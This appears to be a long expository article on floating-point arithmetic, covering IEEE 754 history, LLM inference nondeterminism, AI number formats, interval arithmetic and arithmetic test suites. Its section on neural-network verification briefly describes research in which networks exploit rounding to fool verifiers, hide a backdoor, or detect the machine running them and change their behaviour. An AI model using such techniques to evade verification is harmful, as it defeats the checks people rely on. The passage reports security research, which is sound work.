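Gradual underflow guarantees that x − y is zero only when x and y are equal. Every number on the three-digit machine is now a whole multiple of 0.01 × 10⁻⁹, so the difference between any two numbers is too. Unequal numbers therefore differ by at least 0.01 × 10⁻⁹. The machine can store that value, so correct rounding cannot round the difference to zero. The same argument works in double precision, where every finite number is a whole multiple of 2⁻¹⁰⁷⁴, or about 4.9 × 10⁻³²⁴.

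Subnormal numbers still have fewer significant digits, and multiplication or division can lose accuracy when the result is subnormal. Kahan gives an example in which x/y is 0.95 but (x × z)/(y × z) comes out as 0.5, because both products underflow.

### The dispute with DEC

In 1976 Intel began planning a floating-point chip, the 8087, and hired Kahan as a consultant. Kahan suggested copying the VAX, whose arithmetic he thought fairly good. John Palmer, who led the work at Intel, wanted the best arithmetic possible because he expected to sell the chip to a mass market. Kahan joined the IEEE working group after its November 1977 meeting and helped turn Intel's specification into a draft standard.

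DEC wanted the group to adopt the VAX format, which many customers already used. The two proposals became closer when DEC introduced a double-precision format with a wider range of exponents, which left underflow as the main difference. DEC argued that gradual underflow would slow machines down, and one of its hardware engineers told the group that nobody could build fast hardware for the proposed standard. Kahan knew of a way to do it, but he had to keep Intel's design confidential.

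Meanwhile, George Taylor, a Berkeley student, was designing replacement circuit boards that would give a VAX the proposed arithmetic. He explained the design at a meeting and, by Kahan's account, convinced everyone there that the hardware was feasible. DEC commissioned G. W. Stewart, a prominent error analyst, to examine whether gradual underflow was worth having. Stewart reported in Boston in 1981 that it was, on balance, the right choice.

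These details come from Kahan, who was not a neutral source. But Hough, who chaired the working group for the 2019 revision, confirms that the VAX format and underflow were among the contested issues, and that the final standard differed little from the draft by Kahan and his colleagues. DEC's concern about speed also had some basis. Kahan wrote in 1997 that DEC's later Alpha processor replaced underflowed results with zero by default and ran slowly when set to comply fully, though he blamed the designers of such machines, not the standard. *The Rise of Low Precision Floating Point* (Lemieux and Overton, 2026) describes subnormal numbers as the most controversial requirement of the original standard and says they are now widely accepted.

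### What programmers could now prove

Once the standard was in place, the rounding model held on every compliant machine, as long as the result did not overflow or underflow. A result that underflows is still off by at most half the smallest gap between numbers. An analyst can therefore prove an error bound once, and it will hold on both a laptop and a supercomputer.

Correct rounding also makes it possible to prove theorems that don't follow from the model alone. Under the model, the computed value of x/√(x² + y²) could be slightly above 1 after its five roundings. Kahan notes that under IEEE 754 it never exceeds 1, provided nothing overflows, underflows or divides by zero.

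Programmers can recover the exact error of an addition. Suppose a machine that keeps three significant digits adds 123 and 4.56. The exact sum is 127.56, which the machine rounds to 128. The program subtracts 123 from 128 to get 5, the amount the addition added to 123, and then subtracts 5 from 4.56 to get −0.44. This is the exact sum minus the rounded one. In binary arithmetic with rounding to nearest, the method works whenever the first number is at least as large as the second in absolute value and nothing overflows. Programs designed to sum numbers accurately use it to carry the lost digits forward.

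### What the standard leaves open

A predictable result can still be inaccurate, like the 0 that the three-digit machine returns for 1000 + 1 − 1000.

Compilers, which translate programs into machine instructions, can also cause compliant machines to produce different results. Some processors have a fused multiply-add, which calculates a × b + c and rounds only once. This is usually an improvement, but Kahan warned that it can break reasonable expectations. For example, √(q² − pr) should be 0 when all three variables equal 2.34. If the three-digit machine rounds each product separately, it calculates 5.48 − 5.48 and gets 0. If the compiler uses a fused operation, the machine may round pr to 5.48 but keep q² as 5.4756. The difference is then −0.0044, and the square root is NaN. The 2008 revision added the fused operation to the standard, so its result is now predictable, but programmers still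 need to know whether the compiler has used it.

An older difficulty is that floating-point addition is not associative, meaning that the grouping of the terms can change the result. In double precision,

(0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 = 0.6000000000000001

0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) = 0.6

Both results comply with the standard because the machine rounded each addition correctly. They differ because the intermediate sums, 0.30000000000000004 and 0.5, have different rounding errors.

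A program that adds numbers in a fixed order gets the same bits every time. Parallel computers usually split a long sum into pieces, add the pieces on different processors and combine the subtotals, so changing the number of pieces can change the answer. The standard's 2019 revision recommends new operations that return both a rounded result and its exact error. Hough explains that one purpose is to let programmers write sums that give the same bits in any order.

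### Language models that answer the same prompt differently

For decades, differences in the last digit mattered mainly to specialists. They now affect whole paragraphs of text from language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, scoring every possible next token at each step. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero, the software always picks the token with the highest score, so the same prompt should always produce the same text.

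In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reported a test of this on Qwen3-235B, a large model with public weights. The researchers sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". Once texts differ, they can diverge further because each new token depends on the ones before it.

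Thinking Machines Lab found that the variation in these models' results came from other people's requests. A server processes requests in batches, and the batch size depends on how busy the server is. To stay fast, the software divides its sums differently for different batch sizes, which changes the rounding. Many people had blamed graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run the models, because they do thousands of additions at once and might combine them in whatever order they finish. But when the lab repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU, it got identical bits every time.

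The researchers rewrote the relevant routines to do each request's additions in the same order, whatever the batch size. All 1,000 texts then matched. The new routines were slower. On a smaller model, a job of 1,000 short texts took 42 seconds instead of 26. Later that month, LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) described adding the same approach to SGLang, a widely used program for serving models.

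These effects are large partly because AI developers have moved to number formats with very few digits. The most common is bfloat16. *Golden Ruler* (2026) notes that it arose informally at Google Brain and is not part of IEEE 754.

| Format | Bits | Significant binary digits | Unit roundoff | Largest number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double precision | 64 | 53 | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸ |
| Single precision | 32 | 24 | 6.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 3.4 × 10³⁸ |
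| Half precision | 16 | 11 | 4.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 65,504 |
| bfloat16 | 16 | 8 | 3.9 × 10⁻³ | 3.4 × 10³⁸ |

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, measured how much the format matters. They ran four models at temperature zero on 12 set-ups, combining two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. One 7-billion-parameter model showed the largest effect on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems. The standard deviation of its accuracy across the set-ups was 9 percentage points in bfloat16, or nearly three problems, and zero in single precision. A researcher comparing two models on such a test could easily mistake the effect of rounding for a real difference in ability.

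The reason is that the two most likely tokens are often almost tied. In one example from Yuan and colleagues, the model gave "have" a probability of 46.65 per cent and "know" 46.64 per cent. On another set-up, "know" was ahead by almost six percentage points.

More digits make such flips rarer, but no fixed number of digits rules them out. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, compared three generations or types of NVIDIA GPU, using three models and four benchmarks. With bfloat16, between 31 and 100 per cent of the problems in each benchmark produced different text on at least two GPUs. A method by Yuan's group, which stores weights in bfloat16 but calculates in single precision, reduced this to at most 0.51 per cent. Cooper and colleagues also found that the number of near-ties within a given gap is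 proportional to the size of the gap. Each extra decimal digit of precision therefore removes about nine-tenths of the remaining flips.

Cooper's group based their own solution on IEEE 754. NVIDIA's tensor cores, the fast matrix-multiplication units in its GPUs, add numbers in ways that the company does not document and that vary between generations. The same GPUs also have ordinary arithmetic units that follow the standard. The group used only these units for the model's main matrix multiplications and fixed the order of every sum. In seven test cases, the results were bit-for-bit identical on all three GPUs. When they ran whole models, only one problem in the four benchmarks still produced different text, and they traced the difference to a routine they had not replaced.

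One source of variation was the prompt rather than the arithmetic. The standard prompt for one model included the current date, so tests that ran past midnight compared answers to different prompts. The date change produced differences on up to 37.6 per cent of problems, which looked like a hardware effect until the group used the same date in every prompt.

If a model always gives identical output for the same prompt, an auditor can rerun a prompt and treat any difference as evidence that something has changed. The answer can still be false, since the model could give the same wrong birthplace 1,000 times.

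### Standards for AI number formats

Chip makers have gone below 16 bits because shorter number formats save memory and energy. In 2023 the Open Compute Project, an industry group, published specifications for formats of 8, 6 and 4 bits. Its 4-bit format can represent only 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6 and their negatives. Each block of 32 numbers shares a scale factor, which lets the format cover a wider range.

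The IEEE working group P3109 is preparing a more general standard. Lemieux and Overton, both members, reported in November 2026 that the group had submitted its draft for formal approval, and they expect a standard in 2027. A compliant system must offer a small set of correctly rounded operations, including a fused multiply-add.

*Novel Aspects of IEEE SA P3109 Arithmetic Formats for Machine Learning* (Fitzgibbon, Wintersteiger and Sarnoff, 2026) describes how the draft P3109 standard differs from IEEE 754. The draft has no exception flags, because checking them would slow AI chips, so a program must check the results themselves for problems. It allows only one NaN and has no negative zero, which frees scarce bit patterns for other values. It keeps subnormal numbers in every format with more than one significant digit.

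Vendors may also supply faster, approximate operations if they declare a bound on the error. The bound is the maximum distance between the returned result and the correctly rounded one, counted in steps from one representable number to the next. Two systems that use such operations can both meet their bounds and still return different bits.

The industry formats and the IEEE draft can assign different values to the same bits. The eight bits 01000000 stand for 2 in both of the Open Compute Project's 8-bit formats and for 1 in the corresponding P3109 formats. Software that moves a model from one to the other has to convert the numbers or adjust their scale factors. The draft also defines sums and dot products over blocks of numbers, but a program that combines the results of many blocks with ordinary additions still has to do those additions in a fixed order to get the same bits each time.

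## Interval arithmetic: answers that carry guaranteed bounds

Interval arithmetic represents each value as a range between two machine numbers, a lower and an upper bound, instead of as a single number. The computer rounds lower bounds down and upper bounds up, using the directed rounding modes of IEEE 754, so the true value always stays between them. An interval guaranteed to contain the true value is called an enclosure. The calculation itself produces the enclosure, unlike Wilkinson's bounds, which an analyst derived by studying the method beforehand.

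### Origins and rules

Several people had the idea independently. According to Rump (2010), a survey of the field, early papers such as one by Mieczysław Warmus in 1956 defined the operations but ignored rounding and had no applications. Teruo Sunaga finished a much fuller account on 29 February 1956, as a master's thesis at the University of Tokyo. It covered outward rounding and most of the techniques described below, but it was handwritten in Japanese, and its 1958 English summary appeared in an obscure journal. Ramon Moore, at the aircraft company Lockheed in California, thought of intervals in the spring of 1958, and his 1966 book *Interval Analysis* made them widely known.

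The rules follow from asking how small and how large a result can be:

[a, b] + [c, d] = [a + c, b + d]

[a, b] − [c, d] = [a − d, b − c]

[a, b] × [c, d] = [smallest of ac, ad, bc, bd, largest of ac, ad, bc, bd]

[a, b] ÷ [c, d] = [a, b] × [1/d, 1/c], provided [c, d] does not contain 0.

Suppose the three-digit machine has to multiply 1/3 by e (about 2.718). It stores them as [0.333, 0.334] and [2.71, 2.72]. The lower bounds multiply to exactly 0.90243 and the upper bounds to exactly 0.90848. The machine rounds these outward to [0.902, 0.909], which contains the true product, about 0.906.

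Earlier, the same machine calculated 1000 + 1 − 1000 and returned 0 without warning. With intervals, 1000 + 1 becomes [1000, 1010], because 1010 is the next number after 1000 with three significant digits. Subtracting 1000 leaves [0, 10]. This answer is no more accurate, but it contains the true value, 1, and its width shows that rounding has lost digits.

The input interval must also contain the true value. In INTLAB, Rump's interval package for MATLAB, typing intval(0.1) produces an interval that does not contain 0.1, because MATLAB rounds the number to binary before INTLAB receives it. The Patriot's constant similarly lost its last digits before any calculation began. The user has to type intval('0.1'), with quotation marks, so that INTLAB does the conversion.

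### The inclusion theorem

Let f be any formula built from the four arithmetic operations, and let F be the same formula with every operation replaced by its interval version. The inclusion theorem states that if each input xᵢ lies in an interval Xᵢ, then f(x₁, …, xₙ) lies in F(X₁, …, Xₙ), as long as no step divides by an interval containing zero. This holds because each interval operation returns an interval containing every possible result for numbers in its input intervals. Applying this to each step in turn shows that every intermediate result, and therefore the final one, lies in its computed interval.

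A single evaluation therefore proves something about infinitely many inputs. If F(X) does not contain 0, f has no zero in X. Testing a million points in X could never establish this, because a zero might lie between two of them. Tucker (2005), in *Validated Numerics for Pedestrians*, uses this to find all the zeros of a function. The program evaluates F on an interval, discards the interval if the result excludes 0, and otherwise cuts it in half and repeats the test on each half. For a function with nine zeros between −5 and 5, it returned nine intervals, each narrower than 10⁻¹⁰. Ordinary bisection started on the whole range would have found only one of the nine zeros, and there are four that it could almost never have found.

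Enclosures also make some program errors easier to detect. If a program should return 0 and returns 10⁻¹⁶, a tester will normally blame rounding. If it returns the interval from 1 × 10⁻¹⁶ to 2 × 10⁻¹⁶, something must be wrong, because the interval doesn't contain 0. In *Ramon E. Moore (1929–2015)* (2016), a collection of memories by colleagues, George Corliss recalls a summer spent finding and removing more than 100 such errors from one package.

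### Why the bounds are often too wide

The theorem guarantees that the interval contains the answer, but not that it is narrow. For example, when x is between 0 and 1, x(1 − x) ranges from 0 to 0.25, with its maximum at x = 0.5. Interval arithmetic calculates 1 − [0, 1] = [0, 1] and then [0, 1] × [0, 1] = [0, 1], which is four times too wide. The upper bound of 1 would require x to be 1 in the first factor and 0 in the second. The rules treat the two occurrences of x as unrelated, so they find the range of x(1 − y). This is called the dependency problem.

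If each variable occurs only once in a formula, the interval result is exact apart from rounding. Here x(1 − x) can be rewritten as 0.25 − (x − 0.5)², where x occurs once. Subtracting 0.5 from [0, 1] gives [−0.5, 0.5], whose square is [0, 0.25], so the result is [0, 0.25]. The program has to treat squaring as a single operation, because ordinary interval multiplication treats the two factors as unrelated and gives [−0.25, 0.25]. For most formulas, no such rewriting is known.

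Dependency can ruin an algorithm that works well in ordinary arithmetic. Newton's method for √2 repeatedly replaces x with x − (x² − 2)/(2x), and starting from 1, it gives about 16 correct digits after five steps. Rump replaced x with the interval [1.4, 1.5] and every operation with its interval version. After five steps, the interval grew to [−12.2, 8.5].

A second weakness, the wrapping effect, appears when a calculation follows a point in two or more dimensions. Two intervals, one for each coordinate, describe an upright rectangle. Suppose the point lies somewhere in an upright square of side 1, and each step rotates the plane by 45 degrees. After one step, the square stands on its corner, and the smallest upright square around it has a side of √2. The next step rotates this larger square, and the side grows to 2. After 20 steps, the side is 1,024. The original square has turned through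 900 degrees, so it is upright again, and its side is still 1.

### Subdivision and centred forms

The simplest remedy is to cut the input into pieces, evaluate the formula on each and combine the results. For x(1 − x), cutting [0, 1] into 10 equal pieces gives [0, 0.3], and 100 pieces give [0, 0.255]. Tucker states that, in general, the excess shrinks at least in proportion to the width of the pieces for reasonably smooth formulas. The amount of computation grows quickly with the number of variables, since cutting the range of each of six variables into ten pieces produces a million boxes.

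Centred forms shrink faster. Let c be the midpoint of X, and let f′(X) be an enclosure of the derivative of f over X. By the mean value theorem, every value of f on X lies in

f(c) + f′(X) × (X − c).

For x(1 − x), the derivative is 1 − 2x. On [0.49, 0.51], the plain interval formula gives [0.2401, 0.2601] and the centred form gives [0.2498, 0.2502], while the true range is [0.2499, 0.25]. The centred form's excess falls with the square of the interval's width, because both factors in its correction, the derivative and the distance from the midpoint, are small. It loses this advantage on a wide interval. Over [0, 1] it gives [−0.25, 0.75], which is just as wide as the plain formula's [0, 1].

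The remedy for wrapping is to use shapes other than upright boxes. *How Futile are Mindless Assessments of Roundoff in Floating-Point Computation* (Kahan, 2006) describes attempts with circles, slanted boxes and, in Kahan's own work of 1968, ellipsoids. Slanted boxes removed the growth in the rotation example, but in general they tended to grow almost as badly as upright boxes. Ellipsoids grew roughly with the square root of the number of operations instead of exponentially, as long as they stayed small, but they needed extra precision and a good deal of analysis.

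### Proving that a solution exists

The interval Newton method fixes the failed calculation of √2 by using the interval only where it helps. For a function f, an interval X and a point c inside it, calculate

N = c − f(c)/f′(X).

The method evaluates f at a single point and its derivative over the whole interval X. If f′(X) excludes 0 and N lies inside X, then X contains exactly one zero of f. If N and X do not overlap, X contains none, because, again by the mean value theorem, any zero in X must also lie in N.

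For f(x) = x² − 2 on [1, 2], the midpoint is 1.5, f(1.5) is 0.25 and the derivative 2x ranges over [2, 4]. Then N = 1.5 − 0.25/[2, 4] = [1.375, 1.4375]. Because N lies inside [1, 2], this calculation proves that x² = 2 has exactly one solution between 1 and 2, and that the solution is in N. Three more steps narrow this to [1.41421356237309, 1.41421356237310].

For systems of equations, f′(X) becomes a matrix of intervals, which is awkward to invert. Rudolf Krawczyk published a variant in 1969 that avoids this. In one dimension it is

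K = c − R × f(c) + (1 − R × f′(X)) × (X − c),

where R is an ordinary floating-point approximation to 1/f′(c). In the example, R = 1/3 gives K = [1.25, 1.583…], again inside [1, 2]. Moore turned such formulas into existence tests in 1977. They rest on Brouwer's theorem that a continuous function mapping a box into itself leaves some point of the box fixed, and here the fixed point is the solution.

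These tests do not require us to trust the program that found the approximate solution. A fast floating-point solver can supply c and R, and if they are poor, the test fails instead of giving a false proof, though a failure proves nothing either way. The tests also cannot prove some kinds of statements. Rump shows how to prove that a matrix has an inverse, but bounds cannot prove that a matrix has no inverse, because an arbitrarily small change to such a matrix can give it one.

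A proof of this kind applies to the equations in the program, which may differ from the ones the user cares about. Rump's example is an equation for a heated metal band. Theory shows that it has only one non-trivial solution with a certain symmetry. To solve it on a computer, Rump replaced the band with a grid of 64 by 32 cells. A verification method then proved that the grid equations have a badly lopsided solution. The enclosure was narrow and correct, but the original equation has no corresponding solution. Only a method that also encloses the error from the grid approximation could have caught this.

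### Rump's expression

People without error bounds often repeat a calculation in higher precision and trust the digits that stay the same. Rump constructed an expression in the 1980s, and published it in 1988, to show that this can fail:

f = 333.75b⁶ + a²(11a²b² − b⁶ − 121b⁴ − 2) + 5.5b⁸ + a/(2b), with a = 77617 and b = 33096.

On IBM's S/370 mainframes the results were:

| Precision | Approximate decimal digits | Result |
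|---|---|---|
| Single | 8 | 1.172603 |
| Double | 17 | 1.1726039400531 |
| Extended | 34 | 1.172603940053178 |

The true value is −54767/66192, or about −0.827396, so even the sign is wrong. The two numbers satisfy a² = 5.5b² + 1, which makes the large terms in the formula cancel, and everything before the final fraction adds up to exactly −2. But the largest terms are about 7.9 × 10³⁶, so a machine needs 37 digits to hold the 2 alongside them. With fewer digits, the S/370 lost the −2 and happened to get 0 each time, which left only the final fraction, a/(2b), or 1.1726.

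The original expression no longer behaves this way on ordinary computers. Cook (2019) got about −1.9 × 10³⁰ in single precision and −1.2 × 10²¹ in double, which nobody would mistake for agreement, and 1.1726 only in quadruple. Higher precisions can still agree on the wrong value, though. A user's results in *Reproducing Rump's example*, a post on a forum for the Julia language, show 1.1726039400531786 at 100, 110 and 120 binary digits, and the correct −0.827396 at 122. Rump also gives a shorter expression, with the same a and b, that reproduces the false agreement under IEEE 754:

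21b² − 2a² + 55b⁴ − 10a²b² + a/(2b).

The repeated runs shared a cause of error, as the two computers of χ Cephei presumably did. An interval version of the original expression in double precision would return bounds more than 10²¹ apart, so wide that nobody would mistake them for a usable answer.

### Tucker's proof of the Lorenz attractor

In 1963, the meteorologist Edward Lorenz published three simple equations as a crude model of the atmosphere. On a computer, almost every starting point moved towards the same butterfly-shaped set, the Lorenz attractor, and points that started close together soon separated. Rounding errors grow in the same way, so a simulation could not show that the equations themselves behave like this. Stephen Smale included the question of whether they do in a list of problems for the twenty-first century.

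*A Rigorous ODE Solver and Smale's 14th Problem* (Tucker, 2002) proved that the Lorenz attractor exists, is chaotic, and survives small changes to the equations. The proof follows trajectories from a flat region at height 27 until they come back down through the same plane. Tucker covered the region with many small rectangles. For each rectangle, a C++ program computed bounds containing every trajectory that starts there and checked that they all return to the region, which means that trajectories starting in the region keep returning to it.

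The program moved each rectangle in short steps from one intermediate plane to the next, rigorously bounded the error of each step, and put an upright rectangle around the result. This can cause the wrapping effect. When a rectangle grew too large, the program split it and followed the pieces separately. The equations are symmetric, so Tucker needed to run the program on only half of the rectangles.

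To prove chaos, the program also had to show that small differences grow. Each starting rectangle was assigned a cone, a narrow range of directions at least 5 degrees wide. The program computed guaranteed bounds on how the flow changes these directions, and checked that each cone landed inside the cone at its destination. It also calculated a lower bound on how much the flow stretches differences in those directions. In some regions the flow shrinks differences at first, but the bounds were enough to prove that they grow over repeated returns.

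Intervals could not handle trajectories that pass close to the origin, where the flow almost stops and some trajectories would take infinitely long to reach it. Whenever a rectangle entered a small cube around the origin, the program switched from step-by-step calculation to formulas Tucker had derived by hand, which bound where the trajectories leave the cube. Immler (2018), in *A Verified ODE Solver and the Lorenz Attractor*, notes that this analysis takes up more than half of Tucker's thesis.

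Outward rounding does not prevent bugs, and Tucker later found and fixed some in the code. Immler then recalculated the numerical part on Tucker's original input data, using a solver proved correct in a proof checker, and confirmed the results for both the trajectories and the cones. That formal proof did not cover the hand analysis near the origin.

### Kahan's objections and the replies

Kahan, who got directed rounding into IEEE 754, has also been one of the best-known critics of how people use intervals. In a 2006 paper, he compares intervals to the boy who cried wolf, because they overestimate errors so often and by so much that users stop believing them. His example is 4x(1 − x) on an interval of half-width h around 0.5. The true range has a width of 4h², while the interval result has a width of 8h. If h is 2⁻²⁰, the result is about two million times too wide. Rewriting the formula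 as 1 − (2x − 1)² fixes this near 0.5, but near 0 the exact answer is tiny, and the rounding errors from computing with numbers near 1 are large compared with it. A good interval program therefore needs different formulas for different values of x.

Kahan's alternative for finding rounding problems is to run the same program several times, rounding up in one run and down in another, and see whether the answers differ much. This requires no new algorithm. Kahan says it almost always exposes a program that is too sensitive to rounding, but isn't guaranteed to.

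Rump concedes most of the criticism in his reply. Some supporters had oversold intervals as a cure for everything, and simply replacing ordinary operations with interval ones will usually fail. For example, the interval version of the elimination method for linear equations breaks down even for small random systems that are not especially sensitive. Moore acknowledged this problem early on. Rump's answer is to design algorithms for intervals from the start, as in the Newton and Krawczyk tests, and he aims for a running time within about ten times that of the best ordinary method. He points out that other researchers used INTLAB to solve half of the problems in a well-known challenge to calculate ten numbers to ten digits each.

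Kahan and Rump disagree less than the tone suggests. Kahan calls interval arithmetic "a good thing" when properly implemented, and he ends his paper hoping that popular languages will offer it with adjustable precision. He objects to using it without analysis, which Rump also advises against.

### The 2015 standard and why few programs use intervals

Libraries used to give different results for cases such as [4, 6] divided by [0, 1], so programs written for one could not rely on another. A working group began to settle these differences in 2008 and published the IEEE 1788 standard in 2015. Revol (2017), in *Introduction to the IEEE 1788-2015 Standard for Interval Arithmetic*, explains that the standard fixes the meaning of ordinary closed intervals and requires most operations to return the narrowest interval the format allows. It permits several theories for the harder cases, although the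 group fully developed only one.

That theory ignores inputs for which a function is undefined, so the square root of [−1, 4] is [0, 2]. This can produce a false proof. The function √x − 1 maps [−1, 4] to [−1, 1], which lies inside [−1, 4], so someone applying Brouwer's theorem carelessly would conclude that √x − 1 = x has a solution. The equation has no real solution. The theorem requires the function to be defined and continuous on the whole interval, and √x − 1 is undefined for negative x. The standard therefore attaches a label, called a decoration, to each result to record whether every step was defined and continuous. The working group argued at length about the extra memory and time this takes.

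As of 2017, Revol knew of only two libraries that complied with the standard, and the author of each had left academia. Earlier commercial efforts had done little better. Ulrich Kulisch, who led a German group working on intervals, recalls showing the group's software to the director of IBM Europe in 1980 and being told that it would become part of every IBM computer. IBM released products based on it in 1983 and 1990, but their success was modest, and the collaboration ended when IBM cut its staff.

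Speed is one obstacle to using interval arithmetic. Yamanaka and Oishi (2015), in *Interval Arithmetic and Its Implementations*, note that switching the rounding mode takes much longer than a single arithmetic operation. A program can avoid the switch by rounding to nearest and then moving each bound one machine number outwards, which is fast but makes the intervals slightly wider. A larger obstacle is the time mathematicians would have to spend developing new algorithms, which most existing programs would need before their bounds were useful. Most users see little reason for this work because ordinary floating-point results are usually good enough.

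### Bounds for neural networks

Intervals are now also used to check neural networks. A network that classifies images calculates a score for each possible label, and a tiny change to the pixels can change which score is highest. Testing can find such changes but cannot prove that there are none. Interval bound propagation replaces each pixel with a range of values and carries these ranges through the network's calculations. Each artificial neuron calculates a weighted sum of its inputs and, in the most common design, replaces a negative sum with 0, and both steps are easy to do with intervals. If the lower bound on the correct label's lead over every other label is above 0, the network classifies every image within those ranges correctly.

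For example, a network might have one input, x, between 0.9 and 1.1, and two neurons, which calculate 2x − 1 and x. The lead is the first neuron's value minus the second's, plus 0.25.

| Range of x | First neuron | Second neuron | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| [0.9, 1.1] | [0.8, 1.2] | [0.9, 1.1] | [−0.05, 0.55] |
| [0.9, 1.0] | [0.8, 1.0] | [0.9, 1.0] | [0.05, 0.35] |
| [1.0, 1.1] | [1.0, 1.2] | [1.0, 1.1] | [0.15, 0.45] |

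Dependency makes the bounds in the first row too loose to prove that the lead is positive, since both neurons use the same x. Splitting the range of x in two is enough to prove it. So is tracking each neuron as a formula in x, since the lead is then x − 0.75, which lies in [0.15, 0.35]. Modern verifiers such as α,β-CROWN combine the two ideas, bounding each neuron between straight-line formulas and splitting the problem where the bounds are too loose.

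In a deep network the excess width compounds from layer to layer, so plain intervals work best when developers train the network to keep them narrow. Sven Gowal and colleagues at DeepMind trained networks this way in 2018. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, they could prove for only about a third of the test images that the classification would stay correct if each colour value changed by up to 8 steps out of 255.

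The 2025 benchmarks in an annual competition for neural network verifiers ranged from aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 neurons to VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million parameters. Success depends on the property being checked as well as the network's size, and a verifier may handle a large network only for very small changes to one image. Qwen3-235B, the language model in Thinking Machines Lab's test, has about 1,700 times as many parameters as VGG-16.

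Many verifiers also run in ordinary floating-point arithmetic without rounding outwards, and this has broken their guarantees. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Kai Jia and Martin Rinard searched for images that only just passed a verifier's check. They then found slightly altered versions that the network misclassified, although the verifier had ruled them out. In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, Dániel Zombori and colleagues designed networks with very large weights, so that rounding errors made the verifier miss inputs that changed the classification. This could hide a backdoor, a pattern in the input that switches the network to different behaviour.

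Outward rounding would make the verifier's bounds valid for the network as a mathematical function. But a deployed network rounds too, and in *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025), Attila Szász, Balázs Bánhelyi and Márk Jelasity showed that its output can fall outside bounds that correctly enclose the exact one. They built networks that detect the precision or the order of additions on the machine running them and change their behavior accordingly, and every verifier they tested was vulnerable. To guarantee the outputs users receive, a verifier has to cover the number format and every order of addition that the server might use, or the operator has to keep both constant.

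## Test suites for arithmetic and numerical software

Error bounds and enclosures hold only if the machine does the arithmetic the analyst assumed, so someone has to test the machine. ENIAC's operators tested its multiplier with cards that already carried the correct products. For most calculations nobody knows the correct answer beforehand, so testers check that results satisfy a mathematical identity, compare them with a more precise calculation, or run a few problems whose answers someone has already worked out carefully.

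### Testing with identities

Kahan wrote a program called Paranoia in 1983 to examine a computer's arithmetic without prior knowledge of the machine. *A C version of Kahan's Floating Point Test "Paranoia"* (Sumner and Gay, 1985) made it available to C programmers. Paranoia starts with facts about small whole numbers, such as 1 + 1 = 2 and 240/3 = 80. It then uses the machine's rounding to work out how the machine stores numbers.

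On the three-digit decimal machine of the earlier sections, Paranoia starts with W = 1 and doubles it until (W + 1) − W no longer gives 1. The doubling stops at 1020, which is 512 + 512 after rounding, because 1020 + 1 also rounds to 1020. The program then adds 1, 2, 4 and 8 to 1020 until the sum changes. 1020 + 8 rounds to 1030, and the difference of 10 is the machine's base. To find the number of digits, the program repeats the first test with powers of 10. Adding 1 to 100 and subtracting 100 gives 1, but the same steps with 1000 give 0, so the machine keeps three digits.

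Paranoia then tests many identities. For example, it checks that 1/3, 3/9 and 9/27 are equal, that X × Y equals Y × X for 20 random pairs, and that √(X × X) equals X for 20 whole numbers. It grades each discrepancy from "flaw" to "failure", where a failure is something like 2 + 2 = 5, and prints an overall verdict.

W. J. Cody of Argonne National Laboratory ran Paranoia on the laboratory's new computers. Cody (1989) reports in *ELEFUNT Test Results Using Titan Fortran under Ardent UNIX 2.0* that one function library on the Ardent Titan rounded √(33 × 33) to something other than 33. The Titan also had the VAX's underflow problem, in which subtracting two unequal numbers could give zero.

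Paranoia's overall verdicts were less reliable than its individual tests. *ELEFUNT Test Results under AST Fortran V 1.8.0 on the Sequent Symmetry* (Cody, 1990) reports that Paranoia rated a machine's Intel arithmetic "excellent" even though it returned 1 for 0/0 without signaling an error. The C version of Paranoia has the same gap because it prints the result of 0/0 but doesn't count it in the final tally.

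Cody and William Waite had published their own tests, known as ELEFUNT, in a 1980 book. These cover functions such as logarithms, sines and exponentials, which IEEE 754 does not require machines to round correctly. One test picks 2,000 random values of x between 16 and 240 and compares ln(x²) with 2 ln x. ELEFUNT converts the largest relative error, E, into a number of wrong binary digits,

t + log₂ E,

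where t is the number of significant binary digits in the format. Cody considered results between 1 and 2 normal and anything above 2.5 a likely sign of trouble. Because evaluating the identity adds some error of its own, Cody also ran the tests on single-precision functions that did all their work in double precision and rounded only at the end. The errors in those runs gave a baseline for judging ordinary functions.

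A wrong function can still satisfy an identity. If a library returned base-2 logarithms instead of natural ones, its results would still satisfy ln(x²) = 2 ln x. ELEFUNT therefore also compares the library's ln x with the Taylor series for values of x near 1, a test that base-2 logarithms would fail.

On the Sequent, ELEFUNT showed that the double-precision exponential function for the Intel chip lost more than 9 binary digits, or almost 3 decimal digits, for large inputs. A companion suite found that a routine for rounding to the nearest whole number turned 16,777,215 into 16,777,216 on both machines. Cody suspected that the routine added ½ and then dropped the fraction. In single precision, 16,777,215.5 is halfway between two machine numbers, and the IEEE rule for ties rounds it up to 16,777,216, so the routine gave a wrong answer even though the addition followed the standard.

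In *Testing the library*, Beebe (2017) writes that the function libraries on many systems were "frankly dismal" until the mid to late 1980s, and that Cody and Waite's book played an extremely important part in improving them.

### Hard cases and second implementations

After Kahan lectured at Sun Microsystems in 1988, some of the audience and several former students wrote tests for multiplication, division and square roots. These became the core of the UCBTEST suite. The programs use number theory to find inputs whose exact result is almost halfway between two machine numbers, where a tiny internal error can change the rounding. On the three-digit machine, 1.43 × 1.57 is exactly 2.2451, which should round to 2.25. A multiplier that dropped the last digit too early would get 2.245, an exact tie, and round it to 2.24.

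UCBTEST also includes Paranoia and a program that compares elementary functions with values calculated independently at higher precision. Such values are usually a good reference, though Rump's expression shows that results computed at several precisions can agree and still be wrong.

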